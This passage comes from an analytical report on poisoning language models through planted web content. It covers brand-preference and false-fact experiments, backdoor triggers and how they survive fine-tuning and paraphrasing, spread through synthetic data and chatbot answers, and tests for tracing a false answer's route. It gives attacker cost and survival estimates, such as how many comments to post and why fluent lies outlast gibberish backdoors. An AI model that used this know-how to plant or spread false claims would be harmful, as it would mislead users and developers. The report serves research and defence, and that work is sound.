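The documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens for all 250. The planted comments in the earlier calculation averaged 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only 3% as much text. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match the experiment. At the survival rates given earlier, the attacker would have to post around 210,000 comments instead of 6,300.

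### Brand preferences

For claims without a trigger, the main evidence comes from experiments on brands. Zhang, Rando and colleagues taught models preferences in 100 comparisons, half about products (such as HP printers over Epson's) and half about facts. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or about a million tokens per comparison. The preferences were still measurable after fine-tuning on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on judgements between answers (preference training).

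Their paper also gives a much lower figure, 0.001%, for the gibberish backdoor, the only attack they tried at lower rates. A backdoor meant to switch off a model's safety training did not measurably survive fine-tuning even at 0.1%.

Graf and colleagues followed up their work on comments by training models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3. They used three pairs of companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one side, put 40 of them into the training data and kept 20 for testing. The score is how often a model gives a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted side than to the same answer with the names swapped. This table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, compared with a clean model of the same size:

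| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The clean 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the planted side 52.5% of the time, close to chance. With 0.1% poisoned data, this rose to 71.5%. After supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples, the difference from a clean model shrank from 19.0 points to 2.6. With 60 test questions across the three pairs, 2.6 points is one or two questions.

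At any given percentage, larger models also trained on more poison, because the researchers gave them more text. Comparing models that trained on about the same amount of poison is more informative. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on about 270,000 poisoned tokens, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times the poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. In both cases, the larger model trained on 11 times as much clean text. Before fine-tuning, then, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the corpus, much as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. This pattern did not hold after fine-tuning, when the first pair of shifts fell to 5.5 and 1.5 points and the second to 7.4 and 2.7.

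The heaviest dose was nothing like a real campaign, because the researchers must have repeated each of the 40 short texts more than 20,000 times to fill 0.1% of the largest model's corpus. The lightest dose, roughly 10,000 comment-sized texts, is closer to what a spammer could manage, and it still moved the largest model by 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 after.

Most of these texts were formatted as conversations, with user and assistant labels. Graf and colleagues also tested the same content without labels, which looks more like an ordinary comment or the kettle page. At 0.1% poison, the unlabeled version moved the largest model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning and by −0.3 points afterwards, which is effectively zero.

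### What this implies for much larger models

The models behind today's chatbots are far larger than these five. If the trend in the last column continued up to their size, fine-tuning would remove almost all of a planted preference from them. But five small models are weak evidence that it would continue, and the results for the two largest are out of order.

In the older experiment, by contrast, Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, after more kinds of fine-tuning than Graf and colleagues used. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The earlier poison imitated the chat formats of five well-known models, which may have tied it more closely to the behaviour that fine-tuning builds on. The fine-tuning examples also differed. And the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter,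 compared with 40 in the newer experiment. Neither team tried the other's method, so it's unclear which difference matters.

Commercial developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Neither team included this step, which could weaken a planted preference further or leave it unchanged.

Brand comparisons may be a poor guide to other claims. A chatbot fine-tuned to be even-handed will tend to give balanced answers about Boeing and Airbus, whatever its training data contained. That fine-tuning would move the scores back towards 50% without affecting what the model has learned about other claims, such as a kettle award. The test also compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so even a 19-point shift doesn't measure how often a chatbot would recommend Citroen to someone who asked for a car.

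### False facts

Researchers have mostly tested false facts by training existing models further. This is much cheaper than training from scratch, but it puts the planted text at the end of training, where less text follows to dilute it.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, looked at competition between true and false statements. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-established facts, and varied the share of the texts that were false:

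| False share of the texts | Answers preferring the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | Over 55% |

(The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, but the results don't support that.) False statements had to outnumber true ones before the model favored them most of the time. The kettle page would succeed more easily, because no page states that the Quellbrook *didn't* win the Golden Spout Award. In that respect an invented brand name is a little like a trigger phrase, and a modest number of pages might be enough. None of these experiments tested a case like that at a realistic dose.

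*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences of all kinds, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers further trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, about 1.8% of the total. They then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The trained models said that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

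Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave 133 or 13 arrests. When the researchers varied the wording and the number separately, passages that paired the correct figure of 24 with the words "arrests for arson" still taught the false story. A model can copy an exact figure from a retrieved page, but training seems more likely to leave it with the gist. If a model learned anything from the kettle page, it would probably learn that the Quellbrook is an award-winning safe kettle and be less likely to learn the award's name and year.

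A learned falsehood doesn't always affect a model's other work much. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. A fixed program then picked a country's capital from eight cards, using only the models' yes-or-no answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than when the models had been trained on true statements.

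With enough text, though, training can firmly implant a false fact even in a fairly large model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 generated documents for each false fact, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They compared this with putting the fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. Both methods got the model to use the false fact in related tasks. But when a second model argued against the fact over several turns, the prompted model often abandoned it, while the trained model usually kept defending it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Training was less successful with blatant falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity.

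This is the clearest evidence that claims learned in training can be harder to correct than claims given in a prompt. It is weaker evidence about planted content, because the researchers trained an already finished chatbot and did no further training afterward, and a web campaign is unlikely to get 40,000 documents about one small fact into the training data.

### Is text written for search good training poison?

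Text that works well in a prompt may not work well in training. Zhu and colleagues found that one convincing page in a prompt produced most of the effect and that further pages added little. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of their training documents was a major reason the trained facts carried over so well to related tasks. Retellings by many authors are therefore probably better suited to training than copies of one page, but a planter can't easily arrange such retellings alone.

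Plain claims in good prose are the planted text most likely to work both in a prompt and in the weights. The comments that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov generated were slightly more fluent than genuine ones by a standard measure, so a filter for awkward text would have removed real users' comments first. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the documents, about two-thirds of the brand claims survived, while random characters almost entirely disappeared.

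Wording aimed at a search tool is harder to judge. Zou and colleagues built each text from two parts, one to match the question and one to supply the false answer. Nothing is retrieved during training, so the first part loses its original purpose. It could still help a model connect the claim with the question, because a question in plain English followed by its answer is almost exactly what Graf and colleagues used as poison. A string of odd words tuned to one retriever would probably be useless in training, and a hidden instruction would leave at most the faint association described earlier.

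By these standards, the kettle page would work well at influencing AI search answers, because it makes a clear claim and has no competing pages. It would have little effect as training data, because it is only one page.

### When a model has learned the claim and finds the page

So far, each experiment has used one route at a time. Suppose a chatbot's model has already learned about the Quellbrook's award, and the chatbot then retrieves the kettle page. The claim is now in both the context and the weights. To find out whether the routes reinforce each other, an experimenter would compare four cases, using two models that differ only in whether the claim was in their training data:

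| | Page not retrieved | Page retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Claim not in the weights | p(y \| q; θ) | p(y \| q, c; θ) |
| Claim in the weights | p(y \| q; θ′) | p(y \| q, c; θ′) |

It is better to compare odds than percentages here, because a page that already works 90% of the time leaves little room for improvement. If O stands for the odds of the false answer, p/(1 − p), the routes reinforce each other when

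O(q, c; θ′) / O(q; θ′) > O(q, c; θ) / O(q; θ)

In words, finding the page raises the odds by a larger factor for the model that has already learned the claim.

The closest evidence comes from Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They wanted a model that would accept any false fact in its prompt, which would be useful for safety tests. For comparison, they trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. They then gave models false facts in the prompt and examined their internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates the activity at intermediate stages into words. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared.

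The original model's activity contained many more of these words when its prompt included a false fact than when it included no fact. A copy trained on that same fact showed no such rise, but a copy trained on a different false fact did, so the training hadn't made the models more accepting of false facts in general. When the original model went along with a false fact, its answers nearly always cited the prompt as the source.

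Slocum and colleagues found something similar in what models write. They gave their trained models a passage containing the false claim and asked what was wrong with the passage. The models usually missed the false claim unless it was blatantly false.

Both results suggest that a model that has absorbed a claim is worse at detecting it on a page, which isn't quite the same as being more likely to repeat it. Neither experiment measured the four cases above. Sutradhar and Roger presented the facts in their prompts as short statements in the developer's instructions, not as retrieved web pages. The training was also intensive. If a real campaign leaves only a trace like the one Graf and colleagues saw after fine-tuning, any reinforcement could be too small to notice.

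Training on the planted text would probably matter most for claims that models are otherwise less likely to accept. A shopper's chatbot already has no grounds to reject the kettle award, so training on it would add little. A false story about the war in Ukraine contradicts a great deal of other text, and a model's ability to recognise it as false is useful to the user.

The weights could also affect which pages an agent finds. The formula for retrieved text, c = R(q, I), uses the user's question, but a research agent writes its own searches. If s is the search that the model writes, the formula becomes

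c = R(s(q; θ′), I)

An agent asked for a safe kettle would normally search for something like "safest electric kettles", and the planted page would compete with other kettle reviews. A model that already associated the Quellbrook with safety might instead search for it by name, and the planted page would probably come first. Even a weak association in the weights could then have a large effect on the answer. This is speculation, but a researcher could test it by counting how often a trained model includes the planted name in its searches.

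## How planted claims return through model-written text

So far, planted text has entered training data in the words of whoever planted it. Recycling is the entry of planted text through text that a model wrote or rewrote. It can happen in four ways, and the evidence is uneven:

| Mechanism | Documented | Only possible so far |
|---|---|---|
| A developer has a model rewrite web pages for training | Developers do this, and most planted brand claims survived it in a test | A planted claim reached a commercial model this way |
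| A model with poisoned weights writes training data | A little of the poison carries over in laboratory tests | The same happened with text planted on the web |
| A chatbot repeats a claim it found by searching, and someone publishes the answer | Chatbots repeat planted claims, and they also cite pages that models wrote | One planted claim went round the whole loop |
| A developer trains on conversations that contain retrieved text | Company policies allow it | A planted claim changed a model's weights this way |

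### Rewritten web pages

Much web text is clumsy or cluttered, so some developers have a language model rewrite it before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted content survives this rewriting. They planted comments on pages that had passed all their filters and split the text into paragraphs of at most 225 words. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased each paragraph separately, in the style of Wikipedia.

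| Planted text | Documents | What had to survive | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 257 | Both | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the question | 310 | The word-for-word repeat | 1.0% |

A paraphrase changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. A model asked for good English tends to drop random characters, which have no meaning, and triggers, which look like typing errors. The harmful answers survived in 70.0% of documents, but rewriting mostly removed the link between trigger and answer that a backdoor needs to work. A fluent falsehood has a clear meaning, so a faithful paraphrase preserves it. Better rewriting models might therefore preserve more false claims, unless developers also ask them to check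 facts.

Rewriting web pages defends well against gibberish backdoors but poorly against ordinary lies. By the earlier estimate, an attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments for 250 to reach a corpus like Dolma 3. If the developer then rewrote every page, the attacker would need roughly 9,600 comments for 250 brand claims to survive and 525,000 for 250 gibberish backdoors, assuming the filters treat both kinds of comment alike.

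Paraphrasing by a model may even help a planted claim by removing signs of where it came from. Suppose a comment under a recipe reads "my Quellbrook just won the Golden Spout for safety, google it!!" A Wikipedia-style paraphrase might be "The Quellbrook kettle received the Golden Spout Award for household safety." The paraphrase drops the exclamation marks and the hint that a stranger was speaking. Graf and colleagues didn't measure this loss, but one of their results is consistent with it. They had planted the brand claims as questions and answers, and both the claim and that format survived in only 34.3% of documents. Nearly half of the surviving claims had lost the format, so a filter that looked for it would miss them.

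The same problem affects several defences that Graf and colleagues suggest. A developer could give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare successive captures of a page to find newly added text, but both methods need the original page. So does a blocklist of web addresses, like the one that removed the Pravda network from a European model's data. A developer has to apply these checks before a model rewrites the text, or record which address each paragraph came from.

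Rewriting could also multiply a claim. If a developer had a model write four versions of each page, one kettle page would become four differently worded texts, and deduplication would probably not remove the extras. Graf and colleagues tested only one version per page.

### Training data from a poisoned model

In the second mechanism, a developer uses a model that has already learned the claim to write training data for another model. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They fine-tuned it on data in which 2% of the samples were poisoned, then gave it ordinary prompts from the same kind of dataset and counted how many answers contained the planted content. In one version, the planted content gave the mathematical constant e as 3.1415926 instead of about 2.71828.

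When Liang and colleagues planted a wrong value of e in sample answers, the attack succeeded in 100% of direct tests, but the value appeared in only 0.22% of the synthetic samples. They give the general rate under ordinary poisoning as below 0.1%, but some of their detailed results are higher, reaching 0.45% for backdoors and 1.10% for the value of e when they planted it as stand-alone text. Even the highest rate is below the 2% of the original training data that was poisoned, so the poison became rarer from one model to the next.

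The explanation is that few prompts touch the subject. Roughly,

P(sample contains the claim) ≈ P(prompt is on the subject) × P(claim appears, given such a prompt)

Liang and colleagues examined about 4.3 million prompts from three public datasets and found that between 0.00% and 0.24% were relevant to their planted subjects. An attacker can't control how many prompts are relevant and can at most make the model repeat the poison in response to every relevant prompt. The researchers therefore argue that poisoning even 40% of the first model's data wouldn't make the poison more common in the synthetic data.

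The 1.10% doesn't fit this formula, because it is well above 0.24%. Perhaps the constant e turned up in answers to mathematical problems that didn't ask about it. If so, a claim useful in many contexts would spread further than one about a kettle. Liang and colleagues also designed a modified attack that raised the rate considerably.

They conclude that ordinary poisoning is unlikely to affect the next model. They may be too confident about false claims, because a small share of a large dataset can be a lot of text. If a claim appeared in 0.1% of 10 million generated samples, it would appear in 10,000 of them. In the brand experiments described earlier, the amount of planted text mattered more than its share of the corpus, at least before fine-tuning.

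If one prompt in 100,000 is about kettles and the poisoned model mentions the Quellbrook kettle's award in 5% of its answers to them, ten million samples would include only about five mentions. A developer who asked the model for an article on every brand of kitchen appliance would get far more mentions, so the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the poisoning.

### Answers that become web pages

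In the third mechanism, a chatbot retrieves the kettle page and repeats its claim, and somebody publishes the answer, perhaps in a guide to the best kettles. The guide is a new web page that search tools can retrieve and crawlers can collect.

The closest thing to a real example is bixonimania, an eye condition that the Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented to see what language models would do with it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two fake research papers in early 2024, and at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. By April, Copilot and Gemini were describing the condition as real. Some scientists later cited the fake papers in new publications, but the account doesn't show that the AI answers led to those citations,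 and the scientists may have found the papers without a chatbot's help.

There is better evidence that chatbots retrieve model-written text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search products. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classed about 16% of the pages as AI-written. Copilot had the highest rate, at 27.8% of the pages it cited, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). The researchers treat these figures as minimums because Pangram missed 31.4% of the articles when they tested it on 105 from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text.

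Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, give a much higher figure for ChatGPT. They work for Graphite, a marketing firm, and used 1,019 questions of the kind marketers care about. In June 2026, 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited were AI-written according to another detector, GPTZero, up from 38.9% in January. Part of the gap from 7.3% arises because Druck and Smith included pages that GPTZero labelled as mixed. The subject probably matters too. Their June figure was 45.8% for questions that compare products, businesses and the like, which would include a question about kettles, and 27.5% for more general questions.

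These audits don't show where the writers of those pages got their claims. Druck and Smith simulated a case where the claims come from a model's answers. They had a model answer a question using a set of web pages, then expand the answer into an article without changing the content. They added the article to the pages available for the next round and repeated the process. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

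The answers soon became almost identical. In the most realistic version, the new articles had to compete with the original pages in a search. Druck and Smith ran this version on 742 comparison questions, with ten answers per round, for up to 30 rounds. The share of questions for which all ten answers named the same products or businesses rose from 7% at the start to 74% by the end.

One cause was that models favoured articles based on their own answers. In a version where the researchers swapped one page per round, the model cited such an article 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for pages by people. The new articles were also better organised and answered the question more directly, but an advantage of about 26 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for quality.

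In Druck and Smith's tests, names that appeared in only a few of the first ten answers usually vanished, while those in all ten disappeared just 7–10% of the time. Survival also depended partly on luck. When they ran the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" nine times, a different set of names survived each time. A kettle promoted by planted content would probably vanish if only an occasional answer mentioned it, though now and then it would end up in every answer.

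The simulation exaggerates how quickly planted claims return through model-written text, because it adds no new human-written pages and always publishes the answer. Druck and Smith don't claim to have shown that this already happens on the real web.

Such a loop could be hard to notice. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim, researchers at the South Korean search company Naver, filled 67% of a pool of pages with AI-written text in the style of search-optimised articles. More than 80% of the search results were then AI-written, yet the accuracy of the answers stayed stable. This is reassuring about the average AI-written page, but a company monitoring accuracy alone would have no warning that its sources had changed. In a separate test with deliberately harmful pages, a traditional keyword search let about 19% of harmful content through, and ranking systems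 built on language models were better at suppressing it.

The largest source of model-written reference text is probably Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025. It began with 885,279 entries, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025). The language model Grok writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations (*Epistemic Substitution*, 2025), and readers can only suggest corrections. Grokipedia uses a larger share of unreliable sources than the English Wikipedia does. It cites the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, which is a tiny fraction of its citations, but Wikipedia never cites InfoWars.

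A false claim has already passed from the web into one of its entries. Renée DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reports in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that the original entry about her contained the false claim that her team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election. The claim had circulated for years, even in written testimony to Congress. It was presumably written for people, so it isn't planted content in the sense used here, but a planted claim could take the same path.

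Other companies' chatbots use Grokipedia in turn. In tests by the Guardian, GPT-5.2 cited it nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports an allegation that ChatGPT did not properly credit it. A claim could thus pass from a website to Grok, then to an encyclopedia entry, then to ChatGPT, with its origin becoming harder to trace at each step.

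Encyclopedias can also have an unusually large influence in training. *Epistemic Substitution* notes that Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's weighted training mix. If a developer gave a model-written encyclopedia a similar weight, an error in it would influence the model more than the same error on a blog about kettles.

### Does the kettle claim fade or grow?

Whether the award story spreads depends on how many new pages each existing page leads to. Call that number r:

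r = Q × P(retrieved) × P(repeated | retrieved) × P(published | repeated) × P(findable | published)

Q is the number of relevant questions that people ask chatbots with search in one round, which is the time a page stays in the search results before newer pages replace it. All the values here are invented:

- People ask 10,000 questions about safe kettles.
- The search tool retrieves the page for 2% of them.
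- Half of those answers mention the award.
- Someone publishes 0.5% of the answers that mention it.
- A search tool can find 80% of the published pages.

That gives

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.4

The claim fades because the kettle page leads to an average of 0.4 new pages, those lead to 0.16 more, and so on. The total, including the original, is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 pages.

Now suppose that website owners use software to turn chatbot answers into shopping guides, so that 2% of the answers get published instead of 0.5%. Then r is 1.6, and the claim grows:

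| Round | New pages if r = 0.4 | New pages if r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original page | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10.5 |
| Total | 1.7 | 26 |

The claim grows only when r is above 1. With the other values unchanged, this happens if people publish more than 1.25% (one in 80) of the answers that repeat the claim.

Growth can't continue at this rate forever, because the number of questions is limited. If every search found at least one page with the claim, half of the 10,000 answers would mention the award, and 2% of those, or 100, would be published. If 80% of the published answers were findable, each round would add 80 findable pages, however many already existed.

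A claim can die out even if each page leads to more than one new page on average. The kettle page, for example, might lead to none. If the number of new pages per page follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events) with an average of 1.6, the claim dies out about 36% of the time, nearly always in the first few rounds.

At a publishing rate of 1%, r is 0.8 and the claim fades. But Druck and Smith's results suggest that a model relies more on articles based on its own answers. If it repeated the award from 90% of those articles, instead of the 50% assumed for the original page, r would rise to 1.44 after the first round and the claim would spread. r could fall if a second page explaining that the award doesn't exist often appeared in the same searches, because fewer answers would repeat the claim.

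A trace of the claim in a model's weights could also spread it. In the example, the search tool doesn't return the page for 9,800 of the 10,000 questions. If a newly trained model mentioned the award in 1% of those answers, that would add 98 mentions to the 100 from retrieval and nearly double r. Training would then add to the search loop, which already adds to the training data.

But the loop would have to run for a long time to supply much training data. If 5% of the pages passed a developer's filters (another invented figure), the 26 pages in the growing case would add one or two to a corpus. Even a year of monthly rounds at the maximum of 80 pages would add only 48, while the experiments on brands used thousands of texts or more. With these numbers, recycling through published answers would change what search tools find well before it changed any model's weights. The result could be very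 different for a news story that thousands of automated sites rewrite.

### Conversations and search transcripts

A claim can also return without anyone republishing it. The kettle shopper's conversation contains a question, an answer and possibly text from the retrieved page. If the developer trains on that conversation, the claim can enter the model's weights. Only the answer is recycled in the strict sense, because the model wrote it, while any text from the page is a copy.

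AI companies train on conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that ChatGPT improves by further training on users' conversations unless they opt out. This training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*. It is off by default for business customers and developers who use OpenAI's programming interface.

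When users of Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, allow training on their chats, the permission includes website contents they attach when asking ChatGPT about a page. A separate setting covers web browsing. OpenAI promises not to train on pages that block GPTBot, even for users who have opted in. This promise doesn't cover the kettle page, which doesn't block GPTBot.

Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that from 25 September 2025, Anthropic could train on users' inputs and Claude's outputs unless users opted out. Previously, users had to opt in. The change covers new and resumed chats and coding sessions, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, which protects users' privacy but doesn't check whether claims are true.

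Transcripts may also contain a growing share of text from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, notes that Claude can increasingly carry out longer tasks and work with third-party apps. An assistant that spends an hour comparing kettles could read dozens of web pages to answer a one-sentence request.

None of these policies establishes that retrieved pages affect a model's weights. A developer can train on the assistant's answers alone and treat everything else in the transcript as context. The model would then be trained to repeat the kettle claim only if the answer included it. The developer might also select conversations by how satisfied the users seemed, but that wouldn't necessarily filter out the claim, because a shopper who is pleased to hear about a safety award has no reason to complain.

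Planted claims could also affect a search agent trained by reinforcement learning. If the agent searches the live web and the system that scores its answers treats the award as genuine, training would reward the agent for relying on the kettle page. The agent might learn nothing lasting about the Quellbrook but become slightly more likely to rely on similar pages. A scoring system with reliable answers would instead penalise the agent for repeating the claim.

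Conversations can also outlast the web pages they draw on. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them, though it won't use a chat for future training once the user has deleted it. A shopper who asked about kettles and got a planted claim is unlikely to delete a chat that seemed helpful, and a publisher or web host that discovers the hoax has no way to find that chat.

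## How to tell which route a false answer took

A shopper asks a chatbot whether the Quellbrook kettle is safe, and the chatbot mentions the Golden Spout Award. The claim could have come from a retrieved page or from the model's weights, and the answer would read the same either way.

The false answer could also have come by neither route. If the shopper asked why the Quellbrook won a safety award, the claim was already in the question. Models also invent claims. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) asked chatbots whether famous artists had criticised the Armenian prime minister. Gemini named a musician and an actress, but the journalists could find no such statement by either.

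Four tests can narrow down the source:

| Test | Points to retrieval | Points to training |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with search switched off | The claim disappears | The claim remains |
| Compare the claim's date with the end of the model's training data | The claim is newer | No result does, because an older claim could take either route |
| Inspect the citations | The answer links to a page with the claim | A missing link does, but only weakly |
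| Give a base model the start of the planted text | Failure does, but only weakly | The model reproduces the rest |

### Asking with search switched off

If a claim still appears with search switched off, the model didn't need a retrieved page to produce it. But comparing one answer with search and one without proves little, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes asking the model Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia hadn't, but the answers ranged from "no evidence" to a flat yes.

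If a model repeats a false claim 30% of the time whether or not it searches, asking once with search on and once with it off would produce the claim only with search on 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). That result would look like proof that the claim came from retrieval. Asking twenty times each way would make such a misleading difference much less likely.

Turning search off may not remove the claim from the model's context, since a saved note about the user can still supply it. And if a model doesn't mention the award with search off, its training may still have made it more likely to accept the claim when search returns the kettle page.

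If the claim remains, the next step is to find out where the model learned it. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models without web search on 75 questions about Russian propaganda, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models*. Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. A low score could mean that a model trained on planted pages, that it trained on ordinary Russian news, or that it tends to agree with manipulative questions. Telling these explanations apart would require an otherwise identical model trained without the planted text. Graf and colleagues had such models to compare with their small models, but outsiders don't have one for a commercial chatbot.

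### Comparing dates

A model can't have learned a specific invented story in training if its training data predates the story. Dates are therefore the most reliable of the four tests, though they can only rule out training as the route.

Sadeghi and Blachez asked ten chatbots whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, a scene staged on video by a Russian influence operation. Four repeated the story as fact. One of them cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published Sadeghi and Blachez's report on 6 March. Two weeks is too short to train and release a model, so the story almost certainly came through retrieval.

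The relevant date is when the claim first appeared, which can be much earlier than when the page was published. The Pravda network mostly republishes other people's material, so a page from this week may repeat a story about Ukrainian biolabs that RT was already running in January 2023. The end date of the training data can also be uncertain, because a developer's published date may cover only pretraining, while later fine-tuning used newer text.

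### Reading the citations

A working link to a planted page is good evidence that the chatbot found the page, but not that the page changed the answer. When Sadeghi and Blachez asked whether Trump had ordered the closure of a US military facility in Greece, one chatbot correctly replied that there was no definitive evidence of this, but still listed three Pravda articles among its sources.

A missing link is even weaker evidence that an answer came from training data. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so it had to work out the model's sources from the text of the answers.

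Taking the page away and asking again is more informative. GDI did roughly this by blocking Claude from using 191 sites. Those sites turned up in the searches behind 30 of 34 answers without the block and behind one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim barely changed (10 and 13 of 34, too few to show a difference). Someone who had only read the citations would probably have blamed the blocked sites. Claude may have picked up the claims from other sites or from the questions.

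### Completing the original text

A base model that continues a planted article word for word at length was almost certainly trained on that text, as Llama apparently was on RT's biolabs article. DFRLab used a base model because fine-tuning hides this kind of recall in ordinary chatbots. Large base models are rarely public, and the one DFRLab used was about two generations behind the leading systems.

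Failure doesn't clear a model, which may have trained on a paraphrase or kept only the gist of the story.

Even if a model can recite the RT article, a chatbot built on it might still describe the article as propaganda when a user asks about it.

### The dispute over Pravda

In the best-known result in this field, Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. They tested each chatbot on 15 claims, using three prompts per claim. The "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, the "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and the "malign" prompt tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation.

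In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each chatbot four times in each city. They adapted five of the questions from NewsGuard's report. Another three covered well-known falsehoods, and the other five covered obscure claims modelled on Pravda stories.

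| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Prompts | Innocent, leading and malign | Yes-or-no questions |
| What counted as a false answer | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| False answers | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Answers with links to Pravda | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The two teams' results differ far more on false answers than on links, which suggests that prompts and scoring explain much of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which is much easier to answer with a no.

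Malign prompts make it especially hard to tell which route a false answer took, because they contain the false claim themselves. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, so those alone could have produced its 33% result if every one had worked. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told the German broadcaster DW that innocent and leading prompts had also produced misinformation, but NewsGuard's report doesn't break down the results by prompt style. Alyukov and colleagues fairly criticise it for not publishing the full set of prompts.

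They attribute the links to Pravda to "data voids", topics that reliable sources barely cover. None of the 96 answers about their three well-known falsehoods linked to Pravda. All 34 links appeared in answers to five narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if Russia had successfully groomed the chatbots, links to Pravda would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

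Links to Pravda are good evidence about retrieval but almost none about training, because a model that had learned Pravda's stories from its training data would not be especially likely to link to Pravda. False answers without a link are the ones to examine for a training effect. There were at least 95 of these in NewsGuard's audit (151 minus 56) and 17 in the later one. Gemini gave 14 of those 17, and it never linked to Pravda.

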